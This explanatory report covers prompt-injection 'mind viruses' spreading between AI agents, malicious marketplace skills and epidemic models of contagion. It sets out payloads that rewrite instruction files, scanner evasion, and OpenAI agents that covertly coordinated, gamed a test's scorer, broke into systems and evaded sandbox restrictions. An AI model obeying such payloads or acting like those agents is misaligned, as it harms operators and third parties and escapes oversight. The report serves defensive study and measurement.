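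The researchers did not assign agents to one kind of storage or the other. An agent that declines to edit its instructions may already be less convinced, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the agents. Only 12% of the attempts came from agents that used other files. The gap also doesn't appear for every payload, since the AI welfare belief spread just as well through ordinary files. Still, making the instruction file read-only would remove the route that these action payloads used most.

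### Idle agents, busy agents and strangers

Among the setups tested, agents with an empty instruction file and no task were the easiest to infect. Giving agents a made-up personality did not protect them. One agent playing a pirate used pirate language to accept the install script.

A programming task reduced the spread, mainly by distracting agents that were already infected. When they woke up, they found their project files and did not pass on the payload. This offers limited protection, because a busy agent may still carry out the harmful action, and may spread the payload when it has nothing else to do. Several ideas also spread in the coding teams, which had tasks too, when the first agent kept sending messages.

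Infection rates also fell substantially when agents read in the opening prompt that they had joined a network where they would meet new agents. They still talked in pairs, but they were more suspicious of what they heard. In the standard chain, agents read only that another agent was connected, and they often assumed at first that they shared a computer with it. The standard infection rates may therefore be closer to what would happen between colleagues than between agents with different operators, such as the driver's assistant and the garage's agent, which meet as strangers.

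### A simulated social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, called Clawstagram, to test whether a mind virus could spread through public posts. They first let six agents running on stronger models fill the site with ordinary posts and comments. A new agent then joined and found the payload in the latest post. If it saved the payload in its files, the researchers erased its conversation, moved the site forward two hours and let the agent visit again. To continue the chain, the agent had to write a post that could infect the next newcomer.

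The researchers tried to evolve self-copying posts on Haiku and Gemini. Some infected the first newcomer, but none infected an agent at the second hop, even when the agents had empty instruction files and the payload was only a request for a harmless text file. The researchers mainly attribute this to agents trusting posts less than direct messages and to the many unrelated posts diluting the payload. In one example, an agent turned a plain request to welcome newcomers into a long reflection on consciousness that mentioned the steps for the next agent only in passing.

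The simulation was unrealistic in ways that both helped and may have hindered the attack. The site helped it by putting the payload where every newcomer would see it. But returning agents often recognised the same few names, so they may have seen little point in posting the message again. The researchers believe the attack would spread less easily on the real Moltbook, and they searched its archived posts and found no clear chain from agent to agent.

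The researchers had some success with a hybrid that combined a post with an ordinary computer virus. When an agent ran an install script advertised in a post, the script replaced the agent's instruction file with an infected one. Because the script made the copy, the agent only had to write a post that persuaded others to run it, rather than also copy the instructions accurately. About 60% of attempts succeeded over one hop on Gemini and about 5% on GPT-5.4, while the same payload failed on Haiku. The researchers did not test further hops. Each newly infected agent would start with the same instructions, but its posts could still vary.

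An attacker on a forum might find it easier to post the same message many times than to use a mind virus, even one that works, because any post there can reach any agent. Self-copying is more useful where an attacker can reach an agent only through other agents, for example inside a company. It also makes an attack harder to remove, because infected agents can reinfect those that an operator has cleaned.

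### What the search can establish

A successful search proves that some payload can spread under the test conditions. The infection rates are for the best texts from many attempts, mostly tested on the same models used to select them, so they do not estimate how often a typical attack would work.

A failed search proves much less than a successful one. The main search never found a deletion payload that spread on Haiku, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then found one by reading the transcripts and revising the text. The failure on Clawstagram is stronger evidence because both methods failed there. Both tend to produce texts that openly tell agents to spread them, though, so neither was likely to find something as subtle as the bias in *Thought Virus*. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all infections, but this finding has the same limitation, because the warning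 describes the kind of text that the search produces.

Many of the evolved payloads talk about consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction networks, largely because Kimi tends to write about these themes. When the researchers asked Kimi for new payloads without any selection, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the evolved ones, and 29% mentioned resonance, compared with 22%. The themes' frequency is therefore not good evidence that agents find them especially persuasive. Removing them usually weakened the harmful beliefs, but some payloads that evolved without them spread well.

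## What has been observed on open platforms?

Moltbook, the forum that Papadopoulos and colleagues copied for their simulated network, opened on 28 January 2026. Its posts are public, so several research groups could collect them and count the attacks in them. The researchers could not see the agents' files, which made it much harder to tell whether an attack worked.

### How agents read and posted

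Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post on boards called *submolts* and comment and vote on each other's posts. An operator signs an agent up by having it install Moltbook's skill, which lists the commands for reading and posting. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report from a company that sells security for agents, the skill also instructed the agent to add Moltbook to its *heartbeat*. This routine wakes the agent at set intervals, by default every 30 minutes. At each heartbeat, the agent downloaded an instruction file from Moltbook and followed it. The file gave instructions for fetching the 15 newest posts from the boards and agents it followed, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the top ten in the "Hot" ranking.

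Agents on Moltbook read text from strangers on a schedule, whether or not their operators were watching. Anyone who changed the instruction file on Moltbook's server could also have given new instructions to every agent with the default settings within about half an hour.

A post on Moltbook is weak evidence of what an agent chose to do. The platform's rules let people post only through agents, but this did little to keep people out. The security company 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An operator could also tell an OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text, and according to Zenity Labs it would comply immediately. Moltbook asked agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person or a model could solve it for a script.

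### Who was behind the accounts

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The cloud security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each (Roytburg, 2026). The site had no way to tell an agent from a script, and Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents himself.

Far fewer accounts were active. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, counted 27,269 agents in the first nine days, and 10a Labs found about 39,500 accounts that posted in the first seventeen. Many of these accounts were also not independent, so a payload could spread across one person's accounts without reaching anyone else's agent. *Agents in the Wild* found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation published the same cryptocurrency message 2,411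 times under 136 names.

Wiz also found an exposed key that let anyone read and change Moltbook's entire production database. According to SecurityWeek, the database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An intruder with an agent's token could post as that agent. An intruder could also have used the key to rewrite posts that thousands of agents were already reading, without needing any agent to copy them. Moltbook's developer quickly fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it.

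Moltbook grew rapidly at first, but spam and a decline in engagement followed, according to research cited by 10a Labs. By 18 March, an archive of the site held 1.4 million posts, half of which mentioned a single cryptocurrency token that spammers were promoting. Most of what researchers know about attacks on Moltbook comes from its first seven weeks.

### How much of the content was malicious?

Published estimates range from about 3% to nearly 19%. The highest comes from *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a self-published paper from a master's programme at the National College of Ireland. The table compares its larger sample with the two other studies.

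| Study | Sample | Period | What it counted | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | 28 January to 5 February | Text that matched patterns for seven types of attack | 3.3% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | 28 January to 13 February | Posts that a language model judged toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.28% |
| Keane | 66,419 posts and 70,595 comments | From February | Text that contained keywords for seven kinds of injection | 10.07% |

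The studies counted very different things. Most of the 18.28% in *When Agents Talk* is unpleasant or pushy content, such as insults, flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Only 1.48% of posts were malicious, meaning they tried to steal passwords, get agents to run commands on their operators' computers, or do something similar. A security expert checked these posts by hand. The figure for the much larger manipulative group, 12.88% of posts, is less reliable because the model and the human reviewers disagreed most often on that group.

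*Agents in the Wild* puts the attack rate at about 4%, although the 15,915 attacks it counted come to 3.3% of posts and comments. Of those attacks, 31.9% were social engineering, which tries to talk an agent into something, and 3.7% were prompt injections (about 590 items, or roughly 0.1% of the content). Most of the rest were what the paper calls API injection. The abstract concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages show only how often people or agents tried each method, not how often it worked.

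Keane used a much broader definition of injection that included advertising and any text telling an agent to take on a new identity. These identity instructions made up 65% of the injections in his first sample, and keywords for them can easily match harmless role play. Direct commands to carry out a task made up only 4% of the injections, or about 0.35% of all items. With narrower definitions, the rates in the three studies are much closer, between 0.1% and 1.5%.

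Keyword searches also miss attacks in unfamiliar wording, and they can count a warning that quotes an attack as an attack. The measured share of attacks depends on the date too. In *Agents in the Wild*, attacks reached 20% of content on the second day, when the site was still small, and then settled at around 4%.

A few very active accounts can also shift the results. One account produced 27% of the injections in Keane's first sample of 47,735 items. Keane lists 4,209 injections in that sample, which is a rate of 8.8%, or about 6.6% without that account. However, he reports a rate of 18.85% and attributes the difference from the 10.07% in his later, larger sample to this account. By his own count, the rate rose slightly between the two samples. *Agents in the Wild* found 25,376 possible leaks and other security problems in a separate scan, and one account was responsible for over 8,000 of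 them. 10a Labs saw a spam campaign publish about 5,000 posts in one minute, which is 2% of its seventeen-day sample.

Keane also compared Moltbook with two smaller platforms and found injection rates of 0.5% on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw. He argues that a platform's design largely determines how much injection it has. But the 4claw sample had only about 5,000 items, so its rate represents about 125 injections, which one busy account could have written.

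### What agents actually saw

Even an accurate count of malicious posts wouldn't show how many agents read them. Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed near the top of the Hot ranking for more than 17 days, and agents kept returning to them and adding comments. A new post on the busiest board stayed in the list of newest posts for somewhere between under a minute and ten minutes. If agents check the list every 30 minutes and their check-ins are evenly spread, a post that stays up for *v* minutes reaches a share of them equal to

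v / 30.

A post that is visible for one minute therefore reaches about 3% of these agents, and one that is visible for ten minutes reaches a third. To reach more, an attacker has to post repeatedly or get into the Hot ranking.

*Agents in the Wild* reports that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts on average, and concludes that the site's ranking amplified them. But the scores are poor evidence that agents found the attacks persuasive. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, or about 27 for every agent in the study. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. The average for attack posts also depends heavily on the four highest-scoring ones, which would account for more than half of the points attack posts received.

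Among replies to attack posts, 4.9% went along with the attack, 7.5% warned others or reported it, and 17.0% discussed it as an interesting idea. But an agent that agrees in a comment has not necessarily followed the post's instructions.

### Zenity's field test

Zenity Labs tested whether agents would act on posts by publishing some that encouraged them to follow a link. The link led to a harmless page on a server Zenity controlled, and the server recorded visitors' IP addresses.

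The researchers' first post attracted a few votes and visits before newer posts buried it. When they published it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplicate posting. They then copied the list of newest posts to their own server, added trial posts, and watched how test agents running on GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus responded. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories, open questions and posts about how agents are set up. The researchers therefore built the live campaign around a proposed network for coordinating agents. They ran it from several accounts, which took turns posting different versions and upvoted each other's posts.

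In less than a week, the server recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. For what appears to be the same test, a Zenity company page gives lower figures of over 900 endpoints and 1,400 requests. The number of addresses is only a rough count of agents, because one agent can use several addresses, several agents can share one, and people could also click the link in the public posts.

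If most of the visitors were agents, the test is good evidence that a stranger's post can influence agents belonging to hundreds of different operators. That is a security problem, because the page behind the link could have contained an attack. But a visit does not show that an agent was infected. Many agents open web pages as part of their ordinary work, and the test did not measure whether any of them saved the researchers' text, changed their own instructions or would have run a harmful command.

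Zenity Labs also noticed other accounts publishing variations of its posts, which is the closest the test came to re-emission. It gives three examples but doesn't trace how they arose. An agent might have copied the idea because the post persuaded it, because similar posts were getting attention, or because its operator asked for such a post.

### The search for self-copying posts

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked directly for spread in the archive of 1.4 million posts that runs to 18 March. They removed the posts about the spammers' token, which left about 700,000. They searched these for language such as requests to repost a message or rewrite an instruction file, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the roughly 35,000 matches. About 2,000 of them, by about 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

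The researchers checked whether any attempt had worked by looking for other posts that contained the same links or unusual names, shared ten consecutive words, or had a similar meaning. Several attempts seemed at first to have spread widely, but one account or a handful of accounts had written most or all of the copies.

The clearest example was a post that asked agents to write on a particular board, save the request in their memory and add it to every later post. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular rate produced most of the copies. Some other agents complied, but the rest of the activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. If the agents that reposted the message had been infecting others, new copies should have kept appearing after the seven accounts stopped. The researchers concluded that the message spread at most one hop from its original source.

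Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that spread on Moltbook in its first days, was a partial exception. Some of its posts contained a request for agents to take the message to other websites and chat groups, and a command that replaced an agent's instruction file and memory with the religion's own text. Other accounts briefly kept posting about it after the main account slowed down. But fewer than ten of the posts with the command came from other agents, and the religion was also popular with people, who may have told their agents about it.

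This search is better evidence about spread than any count of malicious posts, because the researchers followed what happened after each attempt. They call it a rough analysis, and it would miss a payload that spread without openly asking agents to copy it, or one that moved through private messages.

### OpenAI's agents on channels of their own

Two incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 show much stronger influence between agents. In both, the agents belonged to OpenAI.

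In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they installed software from the same internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how they left each other messages on this server by putting them in folder names. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

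Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models, which were running with reduced safeguards, used unauthorised channels and broke into systems at both companies.

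Instructions passed along chains of these agents. One agent gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agent runs and found that 9 had received work that began with this agent. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they call unreliable. A small part of the agents' communication was also missing.

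This influence required no attacker or payload. The agents were already trying to pass the same test, and they picked up a way to do so from the board even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. It would be harder to persuade the driver's assistant to work for a stranger, because it doesn't share the stranger's goal.

The other incident took place on DSEwiki, a little-used, 25-year-old German-language wiki. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published about 18,000 posts from it in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given agents a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and had allowed them to read websites but not write to them. The agents found a way to write to the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity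 fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out.

The posts appeared over six weeks under 3,700 different names that the agents had given themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Von Arx and her colleagues believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Because Von Arx's team could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, they can't say how much a post changed what its readers did.

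OpenAI ran all the agents in both incidents, so neither is a case of contagion between developers. But the wiki was open to everyone, and an agent from another developer could have come across the posts while searching the web.

There may be more cases like this. Within hours of the discovery, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) mentioned hints of activity on other wikis. Six days later, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are small, and much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. The volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company, so they can't tell whether one operator or several run the agents there.

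### Malicious content, compromised agents and onward spread

Researchers have documented malicious content on Moltbook. One account described in Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* attracted agents with a post that claimed to reveal its owner's cryptocurrency key. The account's other posts contained hidden instructions for building a skill that would transfer funds without the operator's approval. Some agents recognised the trap and warned others in the comments.

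Compromised agents are harder to document. Zenity Labs did not verify whether this attack ever succeeded, and an agent that lost its operator's money might leave no trace on the forum. The agents that reposted a message when a stranger told them to are better evidence of compromise, because they did at least part of what the attacker wanted. But outsiders cannot check whether those agents saved the request in their files or whether their operators had approved it.

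There is even less evidence of onward spread. OpenAI's agents passed instructions along chains, but they shared a developer and a goal, and no attacker had taken control of the first one. On Moltbook, the best-supported cases end after one hop, and no study of the site has shown a payload passing from one operator's agent to a second operator's and then to a third's. An investigator would need the files of at least two agents from before and after they read the payload to show this, and those files are on their operators' computers.

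## How do skill marketplaces spread attacks between agents that never talk?

An attacker can reach many operators' agents by uploading one malicious skill to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and waiting for operators to install it. No agent has to infect another, and the agents that load the skill may run on different models and never exchange a message.

This kind of spread grows differently from a chain of infections. If each infected agent infects two others, a chain needs eight hops to reach about 500 agents, and it can die out on the way. A skill can reach that many from a single listing. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads by 22 June 2026. The number of infected agents is roughly

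installations × share of installations in which the attack works,

so even an attack that rarely works will infect some agents if enough operators install the skill. Downloads are only a rough guide to installations, because one operator can download a skill repeatedly.

### What an agent gives a skill

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. At the start of a session, the agent reads the skill's name and description. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. For example, the driver's assistant might load a skill for comparing repair quotes and follow its steps to do the job.

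By default, a skill on OpenClaw has the same rights as the agent that loads it. According to Snyk (2026), which sells security tools to software developers, these rights include running commands on the operator's computer, reading and changing files, using stored passwords and sending messages. Even a skill that only summarises videos gets all of them. A skill can also tell the agent to copy text into its persistent instruction file, where it stays even if the operator deletes the skill.

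Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, measured how much one file can change a model's behaviour. They built a simple agent that takes its main instructions from a text file, and asked it 270 questions that a model should refuse, on subjects such as malware and physical harm. With a harmless one-line file, seven open models gave forbidden answers 0.5% of the time on average. With a jailbreak in the file, the average rose to 44.8%. GLM-5.3-Flash resisted best, giving forbidden answers 13.7% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B did worst, at 68.9%. The same file worked to some extent on every model, which is useful to an attacker who can't know which models will load a skill.

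The test left out much of what happens when a real agent loads a skill. The file supplied all of the agent's main instructions, whereas a real skill is one of several texts the agent reads. The agent only answered questions and passed nothing on to other agents. Manjusha and Emani used another model to grade the answers and have not yet checked its grades against human ones. They also did not try the same jailbreak in an ordinary user message, so their results don't show whether putting it in a file made it more effective.

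### How many malicious skills were there?

In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish skills on the ClawHub marketplace. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

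Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. The 1,467 "malicious payloads" in Snyk's headline are skills with any security flaw, including passwords published by accident. Snyk's warning that a recently installed skill has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw would be true only if operators chose skills at random. But the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills had received 47% of all downloads by June, and Snyk's detectors found no critical flaws in the top 100 skills on skills.sh.

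The security company Antiy found the most malicious skills, at least 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy traced them to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and two accounts had published 81% of them. The totals therefore depend heavily on how many copies a few publishers uploaded. None of these counts measures how many agents or people the skills harmed. Download figures don't reliably measure this either, because the attackers inflated them to raise their skills' rankings.

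### What the skills did

Koi attributes 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video tools and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own software. Each came with instructions to install another program that it supposedly needed to work. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the month to steal saved passwords, browser data and wallets. On Windows, they led to a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't scan.

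Either a person or an agent could follow these steps, and researchers classify them differently. Snyk reports prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills, while Guo and colleagues found almost none in theirs. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions. Snyk's scanner counts a disguised installation command as prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues mostly classify such commands as malware delivery.

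Guo and colleagues classified only 12 of the 703 skills as targeting the agent's own goals or instructions. Some of these rewrote the agent's purpose and instructed it to collect other agents' instructions and spread the new purpose to those agents. These skills resemble the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. But Guo and colleagues examined the skills rather than the agents that installed them, so their study doesn't show whether the purpose spread.

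A skill can also coordinate agents that have no contact with each other. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one that had agents send cryptocurrency to its publisher's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy a new token cheaply, give some to the agents, and then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents took part.

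### What ClawHub changed

After the first reports, ClawHub began using VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw's announcement, VirusTotal scans every skill when it is published and again each day, and a language model assesses what the skill would do. ClawHub approves skills with a clean result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It added another scanner, ClawScan, and announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help with screening. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that by late June, listings also showed the results of five checks by a language model, one of which covers how the skill installs itself.

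Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the same false requirement as ClawHavoc but different malware and a new server. Another hid known malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but operators could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

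### Why scanners miss plain instructions

Registries such as npm and PyPI, which distribute packages of JavaScript and Python code, have the same problem with misspelled names and malicious publishers. They commonly scan packages for malware, which works best when an attack leaves something recognisable, such as a known malicious program or a suspicious command. Some skills contain the same traces. Guo and colleagues found one with nearly the same backdoor as a PyPI package, but it connected to a different address.

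An attacker can also write the harmful step in ordinary language. The skill for comparing repair quotes might tell the driver's assistant to send a copy of every quote to an outside address for checking. This instruction contains no malicious code, and an assistant that handles quotes has to send messages anyway. To recognise the attack, a scanner has to judge whether the step serves the skill's stated purpose. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that malicious instructions in natural language won't trigger a virus signature.

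ClawHub also can't treat every privileged action, such as running a command or using a password, as a warning sign. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for twelve kinds of privileged action and found at least one kind in 85% of the skills.

Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular, apparently harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves, to include methods that are rare on ClawHub, and checked that each attack worked. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills but only 21.6% of the full set, because it was good at recognising the malware that most of the real skills delivered. Its detection rate on past attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how it would perform if attackers switched to plain instructions.

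The best scanner, made by Sentry, uses a language model and detected 98.4% of the malicious skills. It detected 97.6% of the prompt injection attacks, according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract describes the strongest scanner as one that "collapses" on them. But it also wrongly flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills. At that rate, it would flag about 15,000 of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which package registry administrators wanted almost no false alarms, and the detectors tested there did not meet that standard either.

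ClawHub's three scanners often give conflicting verdicts. Xiong and Zhang found conflicts on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, and all three scanners flagged only 446. Two people experienced in software security then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed human review, the scanners had flagged between 22% and 61%. A skill can need review without being malicious. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the versions scanned, so the percentages may not hold for the whole marketplace.

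### Signing and removal

A digital signature shows that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It can stop an intruder from secretly replacing a trusted publisher's work, but it would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed their own malware. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so a banned publisher can return under a new name.

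Operators can also pin a skill, which means accepting only a file that matches a known fingerprint. Manjusha and Emani recommend both signing and pinning but have not tested either. Pinning doesn't help when a skill fetches new instructions each time it runs. Unit 42 found a financial advice skill that downloaded a list of products and commission links before every answer. Its publisher could change what the agents recommended without changing the skill.

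Removing a package from a registry or a skill from a marketplace doesn't affect installed copies, and deleting an installed skill may not be enough. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that set up a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was deleted. Koi offers a skill that checks an agent's other skills against a list of known malicious ones. Operators have to choose such tools carefully, because Koi also found malicious skills that posed as security scanners.

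Removing skills can also make attacks harder to study. Guo and colleagues had to recover deleted skills from the public history of ClawHub's files. Xiong and Zhang report that this archive became inaccessible between March and June, and that they could continue their work because they had kept a copy.

### When an infected agent recommends a skill

AgentWorm's skill route combines a marketplace with a chain of agents. Each infected agent recommends a malicious skill whose set-up steps install the payload. This route succeeded in 82% of Zhang and colleagues' trials across the five models, compared with 55% when the agent sent the payload as a message and 51% when it posted a web link. The skill route infected four of the models in 87–91% of trials and Kimi-K2.5 in 53%. Zhang and colleagues also added security rules to the agents' instructions, the strictest of which explicitly prohibited agents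 from changing their own files to follow a skill's set-up steps. With these rules, the skill route still succeeded half the time on the four models tested, down from 81% without them.

The researchers supplied the malicious skill themselves, so these rates don't show whether the skill would get past ClawHub's checks. Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 report no case of an infected agent recommending a malicious skill to another agent on the real marketplace.

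ClawHub could stop an attack from spreading through a skill by removing that skill's listing, which would block all the chains at once. It doesn't have this option when agents send the payload to each other as text. The attacker could upload the skill again under another name, but would then need a way to tell the infected agents about the change. One of AgentWorm's payloads could do this, because it fetches new instructions from the attacker's server.

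## When does an infection take off, and when does it die out?

An infection tends to grow if each infected agent infects more than one other before somebody cleans it. The average number it infects, in a population where nobody else is infected yet, is the *reproduction number*, R₀. The rule from the mind virus chains, *k* > 1/*p*, already contains this idea, with *k* as the number of agents that an infected agent meets. On a live platform, *k* depends on how long the agent stays infected, so it helps to split it up:

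R₀ = c × p × D

Here *c* is the number of agents an infected agent contacts per cycle, *p* is the chance that a contact leads to infection, and *D* is the number of cycles before somebody cleans the infected agent. A cycle is one round of contacts, such as a heartbeat on Moltbook.

Suppose the driver's assistant is infected and contacts five agents per cycle. If 40% of these contacts succeed, it causes 5 × 0.4 = 2 new infections per cycle. If other agents read and act on only one message in twenty, the figure drops to 0.1. But an assistant that stays infected for 20 cycles still infects two others, so a long infection can make up for most messages being ignored.

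### The threshold of 1

When R₀ is below 1, chains of infection die out, though they can still do damage first. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which one infected agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R₀) infections in total, including its own. That is two agents at an R₀ of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. At an R₀ of 0.9, an attacker who infects 1,000 agents through a malicious skill could therefore reach about 10,000.

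The threshold also assumes that no infected agents arrive from outside. *Epidemic Transmission Modelling on the Birth-death Evolving Network with Indirect Contacts* (2026) simulated a network whose members come and go. The infection died out at or below the calculated threshold and persisted above it, but all newcomers were uninfected, because infected ones would have kept the infection going at any rate of spread. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts on a forum keeps an infection going in the same way.

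The *susceptible-infected-susceptible* (SIS) model describes what happens above the threshold. Susceptible agents become infected, and cleaned agents become susceptible again. This suits AI agents, because deleting a payload does not stop an agent from accepting it the next time. If *i* is the share of agents infected, its change over one cycle is

Δi = c × p × i × (1 − i) − i / D.

The first term counts new infections, which become rarer as fewer agents are left to infect. The second counts agents that somebody cleans. When R₀ is above 1, the two terms balance at

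i = 1 − 1/R₀.

The table applies this to the driver's assistant, with a third case in which operators clean their agents sooner.

| New infections per cycle | Cycles infected | R₀ | Early change per cycle | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | +195% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | +5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −10% | 0% |

Even if an infection persists, it spreads more slowly when each infected agent infects fewer others. If each one infects an average of 2 others per cycle, the number of infected agents almost triples every cycle. At an average of 0.1, the number takes about 14 cycles to double, which gives operators much longer to notice.

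Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, use the same kind of equation for agents that meet in random pairs. Only one agent in each pair can pass on the payload, so the infection persists if the chance of catching it is more than twice the chance of recovering. They simulated 128 agents, all running the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, and without a defense the attack reached every agent within 24 rounds. But the payload was an image, which agents passed on unchanged, and the random pairing guaranteed the mixing that the equation assumes.

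### AgentWorm's projection

Zhang and colleagues used an SIS model to project how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. They multiplied the five contacts by the attack's success rate against each model to estimate new infections per infected agent per cycle. The estimates ranged from 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, to 4.20 for Minimax-M2.5. They projected that, in the long run, about 95% of agents would be infected with Kimi and 97% with Minimax.

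The paper labels the figures from 2.00 to 4.20 as R₀, but they cover only one cycle. Its threshold ratio, which ranges from 21 to 32, compares the rate of infection with the rate of cleaning, so it covers the whole time an agent stays infected. This makes it closer to R₀ as defined above.

Multiplying the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle by 20 cycles would give 40 to 84. Zhang and colleagues get lower values because they convert the infection and cleaning rates to continuous time. For Kimi, each infected agent infects two more per cycle, which triples the total, so the growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10. The cleaning rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.0513, so the ratio is about 21.

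With ratios this high, a model's resistance hardly affects the final share: a ratio of 21 gives 1 − 1/21, or 95%, and a ratio of 32 gives 97%. The 95% for Kimi depends more on the assumptions about contacts and cleaning than on any measurement of Kimi. If operators cleaned half of all infected agents every cycle, the projected share would be between 37% and 58%.

Near the threshold, the order of events can determine whether an infection grows. The paper projects that the infection dies out with one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 63%, and half of infected agents cleaned each cycle. This is right if cleaning comes before an infected agent's first contact, because the agent then has an average of one cycle to infect others, and R₀ is 0.63. If cleaning comes after that contact, the agent has an average of two cycles, R₀ is 1.26, and the infection grows.

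### Where the assumptions may fail

The projection assumes *uniform mixing*, meaning every agent is equally likely to meet every other. An infected agent that makes five contacts per cycle for 20 cycles would then reach about 100 different agents. In a group chat with the same five members, it can infect only those five, apart from reinfecting any that their operators have cleaned, so a reproduction number of 21 is impossible however long the agent stays infected. Repeated contact makes less difference in the diluted example, where each contact has a 2% chance of causing an infection and 20 cycles with the same five agents lead to about 1.7 infections instead of 2.

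The projection also applies laboratory success rates, which include retries, to every contact. Counting only first attempts, which succeeded in 22% of trials with Kimi and 62% with Minimax, would reduce the projected infections per cycle to between 1.1 and 3.1. Zhang and colleagues also note that real operators change the default settings and that some platforms may cut off or filter long messages. But their success rates leave out agents that pass on the payload without executing it, which makes the projection too low.

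Wu and colleagues measured something closer to the effect of a single contact. They gave agents the record of a half-finished harmful task as if it were their own earlier work, and told them to continue. Across four model setups and 20 scenarios, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% during normal tasks. But the test gave every agent the record and didn't require any of them to pass it on, so Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R₀ directly from such results.

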